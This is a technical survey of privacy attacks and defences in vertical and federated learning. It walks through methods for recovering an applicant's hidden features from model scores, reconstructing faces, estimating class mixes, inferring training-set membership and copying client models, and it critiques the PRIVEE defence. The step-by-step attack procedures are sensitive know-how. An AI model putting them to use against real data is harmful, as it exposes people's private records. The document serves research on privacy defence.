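With the frequency-hiding codes, the bank sees each number from 1 to 10 once. It can still guess that the lowest 20% of codes belong to people with low savings, which happens to be correct here. Such guesses worked less well on databases. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Frequency-revealing attacks against Frequency-hiding Order-preserving Encryption* that an attack using order alone recovered at most 30% of the values in one earlier study and 15% in another.

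If the system encrypts each confidence vector under a new key, an ideal frequency-hiding scheme reveals only the ranking, with ties broken at random. The bank can still use the inequalities, so the false-income attack still works. Only the frequency-hiding form of order-preserving encryption hides how often values repeat, though Madabushi and colleagues attribute this property to order-preserving encryption in general.

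Maffei and colleagues found a flaw in Kerschbaum's security definition. The definition requires that an observer cannot distinguish two lists of values if at least one ordering fits both. The lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 1, 2, 2 meet this condition because both fit the order 1, 2, 3, 4. But random tie-breaking can put 1, 1, 2, 2 in four orders, three of which are impossible for 1, 2, 3, 4. An observer who sees one of those three can tell that the list was the one with repeats.

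Maffei and colleagues proved that no order-preserving scheme can meet the definition on its natural reading, because the definition would require the scheme to hide the order too. They corrected the definition by giving the encryption step a chosen order as input, and proved that an adapted version of Kerschbaum's scheme satisfies the corrected version.

Cao and colleagues later showed that the codes themselves can reveal the frequencies. Kerschbaum's scheme places each new code halfway between its neighbours. A repeated value's new code goes above or below its earlier codes at random, but always below the codes for larger values, so codes crowd together where one value ends and the next begins. In one of their examples, with six 7s and six 8s, the highest code for a 7 is 704 and the lowest for an 8 is 720, a gap of 16, while most other gaps are 64 or more. An observer can look for this crowding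 and estimate how many times each value occurs.

Cao and colleagues also attacked two other frequency-hiding schemes, using partial information about which codes the database received earlier. Across three real datasets, their attacks recovered more than 90% of the frequencies the schemes were meant to hide. The recovered frequencies make frequency analysis possible again, though they do not directly reveal the values. The attacks need many codes under one key, so they would be of little use against a system that changes the key for every confidence vector.

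*Strengthening Order Preserving Encryption with Differential Privacy* (2020) takes another approach, adding a differentially private step to the encryption so that the codes preserve the order of randomised values instead of the true ones. Applied to confidence scores, this would sometimes change which class ranks highest, unless the designer protected the winning class separately.

*FHE-SQL* (2025) proposes fully homomorphic encryption for databases, which hides both order and repeats from the server. It would not help in the bank's case, because the bank has to read the result.

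## Experiments on recovering another party's features

The bank can solve for hidden features directly only when the logits depend on them linearly. For trees and neural networks, researchers have tested other attacks on real data. They usually take a public dataset, give some of its columns to a simulated active party and the rest to a simulated passive party, and train a joint model on all the columns. The active party then sees the model's output for new records and estimates the passive party's values. Most of these tests rescale every feature to between 0 and 1 and report the mean squared error, where 0 means exact recovery.

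Luo and colleagues used four such datasets and varied the passive party's share of the features from 10% to 60%.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 20 | 2 |
| Credit card | 30,000 | 23 | 2 |
| Drive diagnosis (signals from electric drives) | 58,509 | 48 | 11 |
| News popularity | 39,797 | 59 | 5 |

### Following the branches of a decision tree

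Their attack on decision trees, the path restriction attack, needs only the predicted label. The active party knows the tree and its own features, and works as follows:

1. At a branch that tests one of its own features, it follows the true value and discards the other side.
2. At a branch that tests a hidden feature, it keeps both sides.
3. It discards every remaining leaf whose label differs from the released one.
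4. It picks one of the remaining paths at random and notes on which side of each threshold the hidden features must fall.

In their example, the bank's tree has five leaves, and the bank knows that the applicant is 25 and has an income of 2,000. Only two leaves fit those values, and a test of whether deposits exceed 5,000 separates them. The two leaves have different labels, so the bank would learn which side of the threshold the deposits are on from either label. In this case, the released label matches the leaf for deposits above 5,000, so the bank learns that the applicant has more than that.

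Luo and colleagues counted how many of the hidden branch decisions the attacker got right and compared this with picking a path through the tree at random. The attack usually became less accurate as the passive party held more features, because more paths remained possible, but on the drive diagnosis dataset accuracy held steady or rose slightly. That dataset has 11 classes, so each label fits only a few paths. A tree also uses only the features that help it classify, so some of the extra hidden features may never appear in it.

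Withholding the scores does nothing against this attack, which never uses them.

### Learning from many predictions

For neural networks and random forests, Luo and colleagues designed an attack that uses many predictions at once. They call it the generative regression network. The bank trains a second model, the generator, to produce the missing features:

1. The generator receives an applicant's known features and some random numbers, and outputs a guess at the hidden features.
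2. The bank feeds the known features and the guess into the joint model, whose weights stay fixed.
3. It compares the resulting scores with the scores it really received.
4. It adjusts the generator to shrink the difference, and repeats this over all the applicants it has scores for.

Suppose the bank received a score of 0.7 for the 25-year-old applicant. The generator first guesses deposits of 2,000 and two purchases, and the joint model gives a score of 0.5 with those values. The bank uses the gap between 0.5 and 0.7 to adjust the generator. After many applicants, the generator has learned how the company's features tend to relate to the bank's, without the bank seeing any of the company's real values.

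This training requires the bank to trace how a small change in the input changes the model's output, which it cannot do with a random forest. The bank therefore generates many artificial inputs, records the forest's scores for them, trains a neural network to imitate the forest, and attacks that network instead.

Luo and colleagues removed the attack's parts one at a time to see which mattered. They used logistic regression on the bank marketing data, with 40% of the features hidden.

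| Version of the attack | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.1216 |
| Without the limit on how widely the guesses vary | 0.1474 |
| Without the random numbers | 0.1514 |
| Without the bank's own features | 0.1705 |
| Without the generator | 0.2862 |
| Random guess | 0.2459 |

The complete attack halves the error of a random guess, but a random guess is a weak baseline. Rassouli and colleagues prove that any random guess does worse than always guessing its average, by exactly the variance of the guess. Luo and colleagues drew their random guesses either evenly from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.083, or from a bell curve around 0.5, with a variance of 0.0625. Always guessing 0.5 would therefore have given an error of about 0.163 or 0.183 on the same data, and the complete attack's error is between a quarter and a third lower. The version without the bank's own features does about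 as well as always guessing 0.5, which suggests that most of the gain came from the relationship between the two parties' features.

The other experiments had similar results. Hidden features that were only weakly correlated with the bank's features and with the scores were the hardest to recover, so an attacker may recover a few features well even when the average error is high. In the bank's case, an estimate of deposits is more reliable than an estimate of shopping habits, because deposits are more closely related to income. The error also fell when the attacker had more predictions.

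The error rose with the share of hidden features, but it was still well below that of random guessing when 60% were hidden. It was lowest for neural networks. Luo and colleagues think this is because a network's complicated decision boundaries leave fewer feature values that fit a given score. On random forests with 10% of the features hidden, the attack got more than 80% of the hidden branches right on the bank marketing and drive diagnosis data.

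### Reconstructing one applicant from one prediction

A bank might need weeks or months to collect enough predictions to train a generator. Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags (2022), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction*, proposed an attack that works on a single prediction. The bank starts by guessing zero for every hidden feature, computes the joint model's scores for that guess, and measures how far they are from the real scores. It then moves the guessed features slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, and repeats this until the two sets of scores nearly match. Jiang and colleagues call this the gradient-based inversion attack because the gradient gives the direction of each step.

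They tested it on the bank marketing and drive diagnosis data, and on two other datasets with four and six classes. For logistic regression, the error was zero whenever there were fewer hidden features than classes, as expected from the equality solving attack. When the passive party held 90% of the features, the error on two of the datasets was a third to a half of the equality solving attack's error. For neural networks, the error was close to zero when the passive party held 10% of the features or less, and grew as that share rose.

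The new attack also beat the generative regression network on every dataset. However, both attacks had only 100 predictions, and Jiang and colleagues say that the generator usually needs more than 1,000, so the result shows an advantage when predictions are scarce. The networks were also tiny, with one to three hidden layers of eight neurons on each side, and the error rose with each added layer. Jiang and colleagues leave larger networks to future work.

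### When the weights are secret

Both attacks assume that the bank knows the company's part of the model, which the company may refuse to share. Jiang and colleagues tested what happens if the bank instead has a few complete records, including the company's features. The bank could get these from its own employees who are customers of both firms, or by creating fake customers. It trains a substitute for the company's part of the model to reproduce the scores of those records, then uses the substitute to recover the company's features for new applicants.

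By their count, an attacker needs about as many complete records as there are hidden features for a logistic regression, because each record gives one equation per class and each hidden feature has one unknown weight per class. For a neural network, the attacker needs roughly the number of unknown weights divided by the number of classes, and possibly more. In the tests, a quarter as many records (fewer than ten for logistic regression and fewer than 25 for the neural networks) already gave errors close to those of an attacker who knew the weights.

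The attack got worse when Jiang and colleagues filled the bank's records with random values, but it still clearly beat guessing. The substitute model did not have to match the real model's structure exactly, although much simpler or much more complex substitutes did worse. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects the company only if the bank cannot get a handful of complete records.

### Coarser and noisier scores

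Rounding the confidence scores can reduce leakage, but its effect depends on the attack. Luo and colleagues found that rounding to three decimals barely affected the equality solving attack, while rounding to one decimal made its error larger than that of random guessing. The same rounding hardly affected the generative regression network when it attacked logistic regression, because the network uses a pattern across many applicants that remains in the rounded scores.

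Jiang and colleagues compared a longer list of defences, with half of the features hidden:

- Private set intersection, a protocol that lets two firms find their shared customers without revealing the others, made no difference. The bank still knows which applicant each score belongs to.
- Differentially private training did not give a good balance. With ε = 10 the attack still worked, and smaller values cost the model accuracy. Such training protects the training records, while the attack targets new ones.
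- Adding random noise to the scores gave a fairly good balance when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Too much noise made the predictions much worse.
- Purification passes the scores through a small neural network that makes confidence vectors of the same class look alike. It reduced the attack's success at almost no cost in accuracy, and worked even better when the researchers trained that network on random numbers.
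- Releasing only the label clearly reduced the attack's success and left the model's accuracy unchanged.

Their second measure of success here was the share of records for which a separate classifier gives the reconstructed features the same label as the real ones. They point out that this can understate the risk, because if the hidden features have little to do with the label, the classifier does no better than chance even when the reconstruction is good.

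Luo and colleagues explain that adding enough noise to a prediction to protect the new applicant with differential privacy would make the prediction useless to the bank. The guarantee would have to hold for any change to the applicant's record, so every applicant would need to get almost the same distribution of outputs. Luo and colleagues propose two other precautions. The parties could compute the correlations between their features under encryption and drop the most closely related ones. The parties could also run the known attacks on each prediction inside secure hardware and withhold the prediction if the attacks succeed, although this could be very slow.

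### How PRIVEE changes the scores

In PRIVEE, the order-preserving defence of Madabushi and colleagues, a coordinator that both parties trust computes the confidence vector, changes it, and sends the bank only the changed version. Take the applicant whose scores are 0.867 for approve, 0.084 for refer and 0.049 for decline:

1. The coordinator ranks the classes.
2. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into as many equal intervals as there are classes. The lowest class, decline, gets 0 to 1/3, refer gets 1/3 to 2/3, and approve gets 2/3 to 1.
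3. It draws a random number u from each interval, for example 0.25 for decline, 0.40 for refer and 0.90 for approve.
4. It multiplies each score by 1 + σu. The scale σ equals C/ρ, where C is a constant that Madabushi and colleagues set to 0.48, and a smaller ρ means stronger protection. At ρ = 0.1, which they use in several tests, σ is 4.8 and the factors are 2.20, 2.92 and 5.32.

The bank receives 4.612, 0.245 and 0.108. A higher score always gets a higher factor, so the order of the scores never changes. In another version, the coordinator also subtracts the same public constant from every value. A variant called PRIVEE-U+ gives each class its own σ, which helps when there are many classes and the intervals become very narrow.

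The method took 1.6 milliseconds for ten classes and 145 milliseconds for 10,000 classes, while order-preserving encryption took 17.2 milliseconds and almost seven seconds.

Since the winning class never changes, the model's accuracy stays the same. But the released values are no longer probabilities, and one in this example is above 4. Varasteh notes that many users need calibrated scores to rank cases, assess risk or choose a threshold. Suppose a two-class model gives two applicants approval scores of 0.9 and 0.8. At ρ = 0.1, PRIVEE would rank the lower-scoring applicant first about 30% of the time. A bank that needs only the best class for each applicant could ask for the label alone, which is just as accurate and reveals less.

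Madabushi and colleagues also prove a limit on how much PRIVEE distorts the distances between confidence vectors. The proof requires σ to be below about 0.41, which means a ρ above 1.15 when C = 0.48. The largest ρ they test is 0.9.

### What the reported errors mean

Madabushi and colleagues compared PRIVEE with other defences on five datasets. One was MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, where each party holds some of the pixels. The table gives the errors they report for their version of the generative regression network, at a setting they call 25% attack strength. The noise comes from a standard method for differential privacy, with ε = 0.5. The last column gives the square root of the error, which is the size of a typical mistake, as a share of the range from black (0) to white (1).

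| What the bank receives | Mean squared error | Typical mistake, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 0.062 | 25% |
| Scores rounded to two decimals | 0.063 | 25% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal | 0.059 | 24% |
| Order-preserving encryption | 0.280 | 53% |
| Scores with noise | 0.896 | 95% |
| PRIVEE | 19.07 | 437% |

PRIVEE's error is about 21 times that of the noise and 300 times that of the full scores. Madabushi and colleagues read a larger error as stronger protection, but no defence can effectively push an observer's error above what they would get by guessing without the scores. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of at most 0.25. Guessing black everywhere gives an error of about 0.11 over the whole image, because MNIST images are mostly black.

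An error of 19 means that the typical estimate missed by more than four times the distance between black and white. The attack went wrong, but the released values may still contain information about the pixels. The errors for encryption and noise are also worse than a blind guess, and the difference between 0.896 and 19.07 does not show which defence is more private.

This comparison assumes pixels on the usual scale from 0 to 1, but Madabushi and colleagues leave the details of data preparation to their code. If they rescaled the pixels to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as many researchers do, a blind guess would score about 1. The results for encryption and noise would then be better than a blind guess, but PRIVEE's would still be far worse.

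The error is probably so large because the attack searches for features whose scores match the released values. A model that ends in softmax can never give a score of 4.612, so the attack keeps pushing its estimates further to reduce the mismatch. The settings that Madabushi and colleagues list for this attack include no limits on the estimates and no generator, and the estimated features are the only thing listed as being adjusted. That resembles the stripped-down version that did worse than random guessing in the tests of Luo and colleagues, who attributed this to its estimates' tendency to drift away.

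Several other figures are hard to reconcile:

- The settings for the gradient-based attack keep every estimate between 0 and 1. If the true features lie in that range too, the error cannot exceed 1, yet the reported errors with PRIVEE are between 18 and 42. The supplement describes these figures as errors in the confidence scores, which might explain it, but then they don't measure the recovery of features.
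- In a test with different numbers of parties, the error of the generative regression network on MNIST without any defence is between 3.8 and 5.4. In the main comparison it is between 0.06 and 0.14.
- With 25 parties and ρ = 0.1, one table gives an error of 18.06 with PRIVEE and another gives 5.48.
- For CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, rounding the scores seems to cut the attacker's error from 0.140 to 0.013. Rounding cannot add information, because an attacker with the full scores could round them too.

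Two of the reported accuracy changes also almost certainly have the wrong sign. Madabushi and colleagues define the change as accuracy with the defence minus accuracy without it, so a loss should be negative. They report that noise at ε = 0.5 changes accuracy by −63.7 points on MNIST and −56.2 on drive diagnosis, but by +44.3 on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and +60.3 on CIFAR-100. Training accuracy without a defence was 75.6% on CIFAR-10 and 71.2% on CIFAR-100, so gains of that size would take it above 100%. If the positive figures are losses, noise leaves accuracies of about 31% and 11%.

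The losses are that large because the method adds so much noise. With the paper's settings, the usual formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.97, which is very large compared with scores between 0 and 1. The settings also assume that changing a record moves the scores by at most 0.1. Replacing one applicant with another can move them much further, for example from certain approval to certain refusal, so an applicant's features are less protected than the stated ε suggests. Jiang and colleagues got a better balance between protection and losses with about a tenth as much noise.

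### An observer who allows for the defence

In these tests, the attacker treats the changed values as ordinary scores, but a real bank would probably know they had been changed. Madabushi and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that the observer knows the method and σ, and under that assumption the bank can undo much of the change.

The bank knows from the ranking which interval each random factor came from. At σ = 4.8, the factor for approve lies between 4.2 and 5.8, the factor for refer between 2.6 and 4.2, and the factor for decline between 1 and 2.6. The bank can divide each released value by the midpoint of its factor's interval: 4.612 by 5, 0.245 by 3.4 and 0.108 by 1.8. This gives about 0.922, 0.072 and 0.060, close to the true 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049.

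Those estimates are good enough for the equality solving attack. The logarithms of the ratios are 2.549 and 0.183 instead of 2.334 and 0.539, so the two equations give deposits of about 8,900 and −2.7 purchases. The bank would replace the negative number with 0. The true values are 8,000 and 3. On the scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error is about 0.012, compared with 0.066 for guessing the middle of both ranges.

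The estimate of this applicant's deposits stays within about 1,800 of the true value, on a range of 20,000, whatever random numbers the coordinator picks. The purchases are much better protected, because the random factors mask their small influence on the scores.

Madabushi and colleagues left the equality solving attack out of their tests because it needs the original scores, which PRIVEE never releases. The example shows that approximate scores can be enough for the attack, at least on a small logistic regression with known weights. An attacker could make the same correction before running either attack on neural networks. Madabushi and colleagues do not report testing this, so it is unclear how well PRIVEE would protect against it.

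Other areas of privacy research have met the same problem. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) found that many defences against membership inference looked strong because their designers had tested them with weak attacks, or with attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) studied attacks that use a face-recognition model to reconstruct the faces it was trained on. Changing only the attack's loss function and making its learning rate ten times larger multiplied the success rate on one dataset by between 1.16 and 6.59, depending on the defence. Against one defence, the rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. The largest increases were against the defences with the strongest reported privacy. These attacks had access to the whole model and targeted training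 data, so the numbers don't carry over to PRIVEE, but the need to test defences with strong attacks adapted to them does.

### The limits that PRIVEE's designers state

Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge that PRIVEE offers no differential privacy guarantee, and they advise against using it for purposes that require a provable one. Their proof that infinitely many confidence vectors fit a single release is much weaker than it sounds, because those vectors can all lie close together. In the example above, every vector that fits the released values has an approve score between about 0.80 and 0.90.

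The protection also depends entirely on the coordinator, which can pass on the original scores if it is dishonest or colludes with the bank.

Madabushi and colleagues also derive a formula for how quickly repeated queries weaken the protection. The expected error in an estimated score falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of queries. For the approve score in the example, it is about 0.17 after one query and 0.003 after a hundred. Simulations with up to 1,000 queries on one MNIST image and one CIFAR-10 image agreed with the formula. Their rule for limiting queries would allow the bank only three if the chance of an estimate within 0.01 of this applicant's approve score is to stay below 10%.

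The simpler version of PRIVEE also protects less well when there are many classes. The generative regression network's error in recovering features was 1.6 to 1.8 on CIFAR-100, compared with 17 to 20 on MNIST, so the PRIVEE paper recommends PRIVEE-U+ when there are many classes. The paper does not extend its analysis of repeated queries to PRIVEE-U+. It lists tests of attackers who adapt their queries, and of tasks that need calibrated scores, as future work.

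## Experiments on inferring training data and models from shared predictions

The attacks on the bank's joint model estimate the features of a new applicant. Scores can also reveal a model's training records. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart published an attack that recreated faces from a face-recognition model's training data, according to OpenMined's *Extracting Private Data from a Neural Network*. The attacker starts with an artificial image and keeps adjusting it until the model gives a chosen person a high score. The attacker needs access to the inside of the model to know which way to adjust the image. These attacks worked mostly on simple models at first, according to *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*. Later attackers trained image generators on public photos to steer the search towards realistic faces, and *The Secret Revealer* reports that this improved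 identification by about 75% over earlier work.

In federated distillation, the server cannot inspect the models of the participants, called clients, but it receives thousands of their confidence scores each round and can usually tell which client sent them.

### Drawing a face from scores on other faces

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) showed in *Breaching FedMD* that the server can still reconstruct a likeness of a person when only one client has clear photos of them. In their tests, up to ten clients train face-recognition models together, with each person as a class. The server follows the protocol and cannot see any client's weights, gradients or model design.

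However, the public data helps the server because it contains clear photos of strangers and altered photos of the people in the clients' private data. The altered photos show these people wearing masks in one test, blurred in another, and at a younger age in a third. The server tries to recover each person's clear, adult face.

The attack uses the difference in confidence between two models. Suppose one client has clear photos of a woman called Anna. Its model will be very sure about such a photo, while a model that has seen Anna only in a mask will be less sure. The server proceeds as follows:

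1. It trains its own model on the public data.
2. For each clear photo of a stranger, it collects two confidence vectors, one from the client's model and one from its own.
3. It trains an inversion network, which takes the two vectors and outputs the photo they came from.
4. It works out which two vectors a clear photo of Anna should produce, and feeds them to the inversion network.
5. It repeats this for every client and keeps the image that is least noisy and least like the others, because only one client holds Anna's photos.

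For step 4, Takahashi and colleagues look for the vectors that maximise

Q = p_client(Anna) + p_server(Anna) + αH(p_server)

Here H is the entropy, which is largest when a model spreads its scores evenly, and α is a weight. In the solution, the client's model gives Anna a score of 1, and the server's model gives her e^(1/α) times the score of anyone else. With α = 5, the value they used, and 1,000 people, the server's scores are about 0.00122 for Anna and 0.00100 for each other person. The network therefore generates a face that the client's model identifies as Anna with certainty, while the server's model scores her only slightly higher than anyone else.

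The network never trains on a clear photo of the target person, but it can probably reconstruct an image of them because the client's scores for other people show how much each one resembles the target. Takahashi and colleagues observed that at high temperatures the reconstructed images look like composites of several people.

An attack counted as successful if the reconstructed image was more similar to the average private photo of the right person than to the average photo of anyone else or to any average public photo. A random image would rarely pass this test. The table gives the success rates for 200 private people and ten clients. DS-FL is a version of federated distillation that uses unlabelled public data, and FedGEMS is a version with a larger model on the server.

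| Attack | Blurred photos (FaceScrub) | Younger photos (LAG) | Masked photos (LFW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack on FedMD | 74.5% | 63.5% | 79.0% |
| New attack on DS-FL | 62.5% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| New attack on FedGEMS | 20.0% | 26.5% | 71.5% |
| Earlier attack on FedMD, without the server's own model | 7.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Gradient attack on weight sharing | 95.0% | 98.5% | 85.5% |

Sharing scores leaked less than sharing gradients, but the leak was still large for FedMD.

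Some of the attack's success comes from the public photos. Takahashi and colleagues use image software to remove the mask or blur from the altered photos, or to make the younger faces look adult, and then push the reconstruction to resemble the result. When they pushed strongly on the masked faces, success against FedMD reached 100%. Without this step, it was still 70.0%, 65.5% and 76.5% on the three datasets, so the attack does not depend on it. Even without it, the scores contained some public information about the targets, because FedMD's clients had trained on the altered photos.

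The attack's success also depends on its settings. On the younger photos, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 5 increased success against FedMD from 2.5% to 66.0% and reduced success against DS-FL from 32.5% to 3.0%. The rates in the table are for the settings that worked best overall. A real server could not check its results against the private photos, but it could tune the attack using both clear and altered photos of the same strangers.

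The attack produces a typical image of a class and does not reproduce any particular photo. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a typical image is a serious leak. If the classes were "pneumonia" and "healthy", the same attack would produce a typical X-ray of pneumonia, which reveals little about any one patient.

### Estimating the mix of classes

An average over many patients can also be sensitive. A hospital may not want others to know what share of its cases are cancers, for example. Shi and colleagues found that a server can estimate such shares by averaging a client's scores.

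The method works because models tend to give higher scores to classes that were more common in their training data. In a preliminary test, Shi and colleagues trained a model on images that included many cats and trucks. On 500 pictures of horses, its average scores were 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck". The server therefore chooses public examples that cover all classes equally, so that any remaining imbalance in the average score reflects the client's own data. It then averages the estimates over ten rounds.

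Shi and colleagues tested this on FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus, whose server combines scores in a way that resists outliers. They divided the training images among ten clients and varied how evenly each client's images covered the ten classes. The table shows the largest error, in percentage points, in the estimated share of any class for CIFAR-10.

| Mix of classes at each client | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus | Random guess |
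|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 4 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Uneven | 14 | 11 | 10 | 20 |
| Very uneven | 18 | 16 | 14 | 57 |

A random guess is a weak baseline when the mix of classes is nearly even, because guessing 10% for every class, without using the scores, would be off by only about 5 or 6 points. The attack adds little in that case. When the mix is very uneven, the same guess would be off by more than 50 points, and the attack does far better. Clients also have the most reason to hide an unusual mix.

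FedMD leaked somewhat less because its clients train on labelled public data before their private data. The advantage mostly disappeared when the public images came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) used a second model to identify a classifier's training records from its predictions. High confidence alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data, because some records are easy for any model to classify. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) therefore compares the model's confidence with that of reference models that were not trained on the record.

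Suppose a client's model gives the correct class of a record a score of 0.95, while reference models trained without the record give it about 0.80. LiRA first converts each score p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives 2.94 for the client and 1.39 for the references. If the converted reference scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the client's score is 2.6 standard deviations above their average. Only about 0.5% of models trained without the record would score this high, so the record was probably in the client's training data.

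To use LiRA in federated distillation, the server needs the client's score for the record it is testing. It can get this by adding the record to the public dataset, since it chooses which examples the clients label. It also needs reference models, and Shi and colleagues propose two sources. If the other clients have a similar mix of classes, which the server can check with the averaging method, it can use their models. Otherwise, it can train its own reference models to imitate the client's scores on the other public examples. These models generally behave like the client's model, but tend to be less confident about records that only the client trained on.

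The main measure is the share of training records that the attack identifies while mislabeling no more than 1% of other records as training data. Random guessing would identify 1%. The table gives the results with 32 imitation models in the first round.

| Dataset | Mix of classes | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Nearly even | 20.9% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very uneven | 9.7% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
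| CINIC-10 (photographs) | Nearly even | 13.8% | 17.3% | 15.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Nearly even | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Purchase (tabular data) | Nearly even | 1.9% | 5.9% | 2.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack still identified 19.4% of the training records in DS-FL when the server could wrongly flag at most 0.1% of other records. Using the other clients as references was also effective on CIFAR-10, identifying 20% to 22% of the training records at a 1% limit.

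How much the server learns from a match depends on what share of the records it tests were in the training data. Suppose it tests 10,000 records against the DS-FL client, and 100 of them were used in training. At the 1% limit, it would correctly flag about 36 records and wrongly flag 99, so about a quarter of its flags would be right. At the 0.1% limit, it would correctly flag about 19 and wrongly flag 10.

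The large differences between datasets probably reflect how much the clients' models memorise. Each CIFAR-10 client had about 4,000 images, and its model reached only 54.6% accuracy when it trained alone, compared with 78.8% on Fashion-MNIST. Longer private training also increased the leak. In a separate test with DS-FL, the attack found 8.1% of the training records when clients made two passes over their private data per round, and 15.4% when they made six. Hospitals with large, varied datasets could therefore leak less than these tests suggest, and hospitals with a few hundred rare cases could leak more.

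Shi and colleagues argue that Cronus leaks less because its clients send confidence vectors, while clients in the other designs send logits. That explanation is doubtful, because softmax removes only one additive constant per example, so the server can recover the logits up to that constant. The difference may come from how the imitation models were trained.

Clients can protect themselves by training with differential privacy, which limits each record's influence on the model and adds noise to every update. In DS-FL, a small amount of noise cut the share of records found from 15.8% to 2.9%, but reduced accuracy from 59.1% to 48.7%. The formal guarantee was almost meaningless at that setting, where ε was above 10,000. Ten times as much noise lowered ε to 231 and accuracy to 21.3%. The estimate of the class mix got worse but remained much better than random guessing, as expected, because the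 noise hides individual records rather than properties of the whole dataset.

A client could also refuse to score public examples that it recognises from its own training data. Shi and colleagues tried two ways around this:

- The server trains a copy of the client's model on the scores it did receive, and asks the copy about the missing record. This found 4.5% of the training records.
- The server asks the client about slightly altered versions of the record. This found 4.2%.

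Refusing removed most of the leak, though both methods still did over four times better than chance. All these attacks assume the server already has the full record, and they test only whether the client used it.

### Membership from scores on unrelated examples

The scores on the remaining public examples can leak membership information by themselves. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) studied this in ordinary distillation, where a teacher model trains on private data and a student model then learns from the teacher's scores on other examples. The setup isn't federated, but the student's examples play the same role as the public dataset.

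In the main test, the attacker sees only the student. It knows which examples the student learned from, but not the scores that the teacher gave them. The attacker trains 100 teacher–student pairs, with about half of the teachers trained on the record in question, and compares the real student with both groups. On average the attack was weaker than an attack on the teacher itself, but the difference varied widely between records. Distillation gave almost no protection to one record in twenty, for which the attack lost under 8 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, under 5 on Purchase-100 and under 4 on Texas-100.

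A further attack uses only the teacher's scores for the student's examples, which is what the server receives in federated distillation. The attacker never asks any model about the record itself:

1. It trains 4,000 models, about half of them with the record in their training data.
2. For each of the student's examples, it measures how the record's presence changes the logit for the record's class.
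3. It keeps the examples where the change is largest, for instance ten of them.
4. It calculates how well the real teacher's logits for these examples fit each group of models, and combines the results.

In one case, the attack inferred whether the teacher had trained on a photo of a red parrot, using the teacher's scores for ten other images. It was 73% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red colours, and a teacher trained on the parrot photo gave them slightly higher bird scores. In this case, most of the information was in the score of a class that was probably not the top prediction. Designs that share labels instead of scores, such as LabelAvg and FedCT, would not release it.

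Over all the CIFAR-10 records, this attack found only about 0.1% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, though that is ten times better than chance. It was much more effective when the student's examples included near-duplicates of the teacher's training records. Clients in federated distillation could therefore reduce the risk by removing such duplicates from the public dataset, but they would have to find them by comparing that dataset with their private data.

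The attack on the student worked better than the attack on the teacher's scores, even though those scores were the student's only source of information about the teacher. By the data-processing inequality, the student cannot contain more information about the record than the scores do. The attack on the scores must therefore have missed some of the information in them, and a better attack may exist.

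Adjusting the temperature does not stop an observer who sees the scores, because the observer can undo the scaling. Changing the temperature had a modest effect on the attack on the student. Lowering it from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of records found to about a quarter, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

These attacks require training many models, but this takes little computing time, at least for small networks. Jagielski and colleagues trained fewer than 30,000 models for all their CIFAR-10 results, which took less than a week on one graphics processor. Getting suitable data is harder, because the attacker needs records similar to the teacher's, and a server with no information about a client's patients may not have any.

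### Copying a client's model

A server that trains its own model to match a client's scores is also copying that client's model. Wan, Gao and colleagues measured how good such a copy can be in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*. In their setup, the server has the public examples but does not choose them, and it receives each client's logits on them in every round. It does not know the client's private data or model design.

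In the AdaMSA attack, the server averages the logits for each public example over the last four rounds, with weights proportional to the round number, and trains its model to match the average. In round 30 the weights are 0.237, 0.246, 0.254 and 0.263, so this is nearly a plain average. Recent rounds give slightly different views of the same model, and combining them makes a better training target. In one setting, accuracy was 68.99% with the current round alone and 71.25% with four rounds. Adding a fifth round did not help.

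The best-known results come from tests in which the public data closely resembled the private data. Wan and colleagues pair two datasets in each setting, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photos. In the rows they label "unprotected", the public images are unlabeled images from the private dataset itself, while in the "cross-domain" rows they come from the other dataset. The table gives the accuracy of the client's model and of the copy on private test data.

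| Private data | Public data | Client's model | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwriting) | EMNIST, unlabelled | 83.43% | 83.79% |
| EMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 82.97% | 82.68% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | SVHN, unlabelled | 71.11% | 71.25% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 53.57% | 53.78% |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet (assorted objects) | 51.14% | 53.54% |

The copy was about as accurate as the client's model in every row, including those with unrelated public data. It was slightly more accurate in most rows, but usually by less than the variation between runs. With unrelated data, the client's model was 17 to 20 points less accurate, so the server was copying a much worse model. Wan and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of public data in different proportions and found that a larger share of private-like images improved both the client's model and the copy.

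It is unclear which client model the SVHN result describes. The paper describes the victim in its main results as a two-layer network, but in a later comparison of network designs, the copy of that network scores 69.33%, and the 71.25% is for a three-layer network. The difference is small and does not change the overall result.

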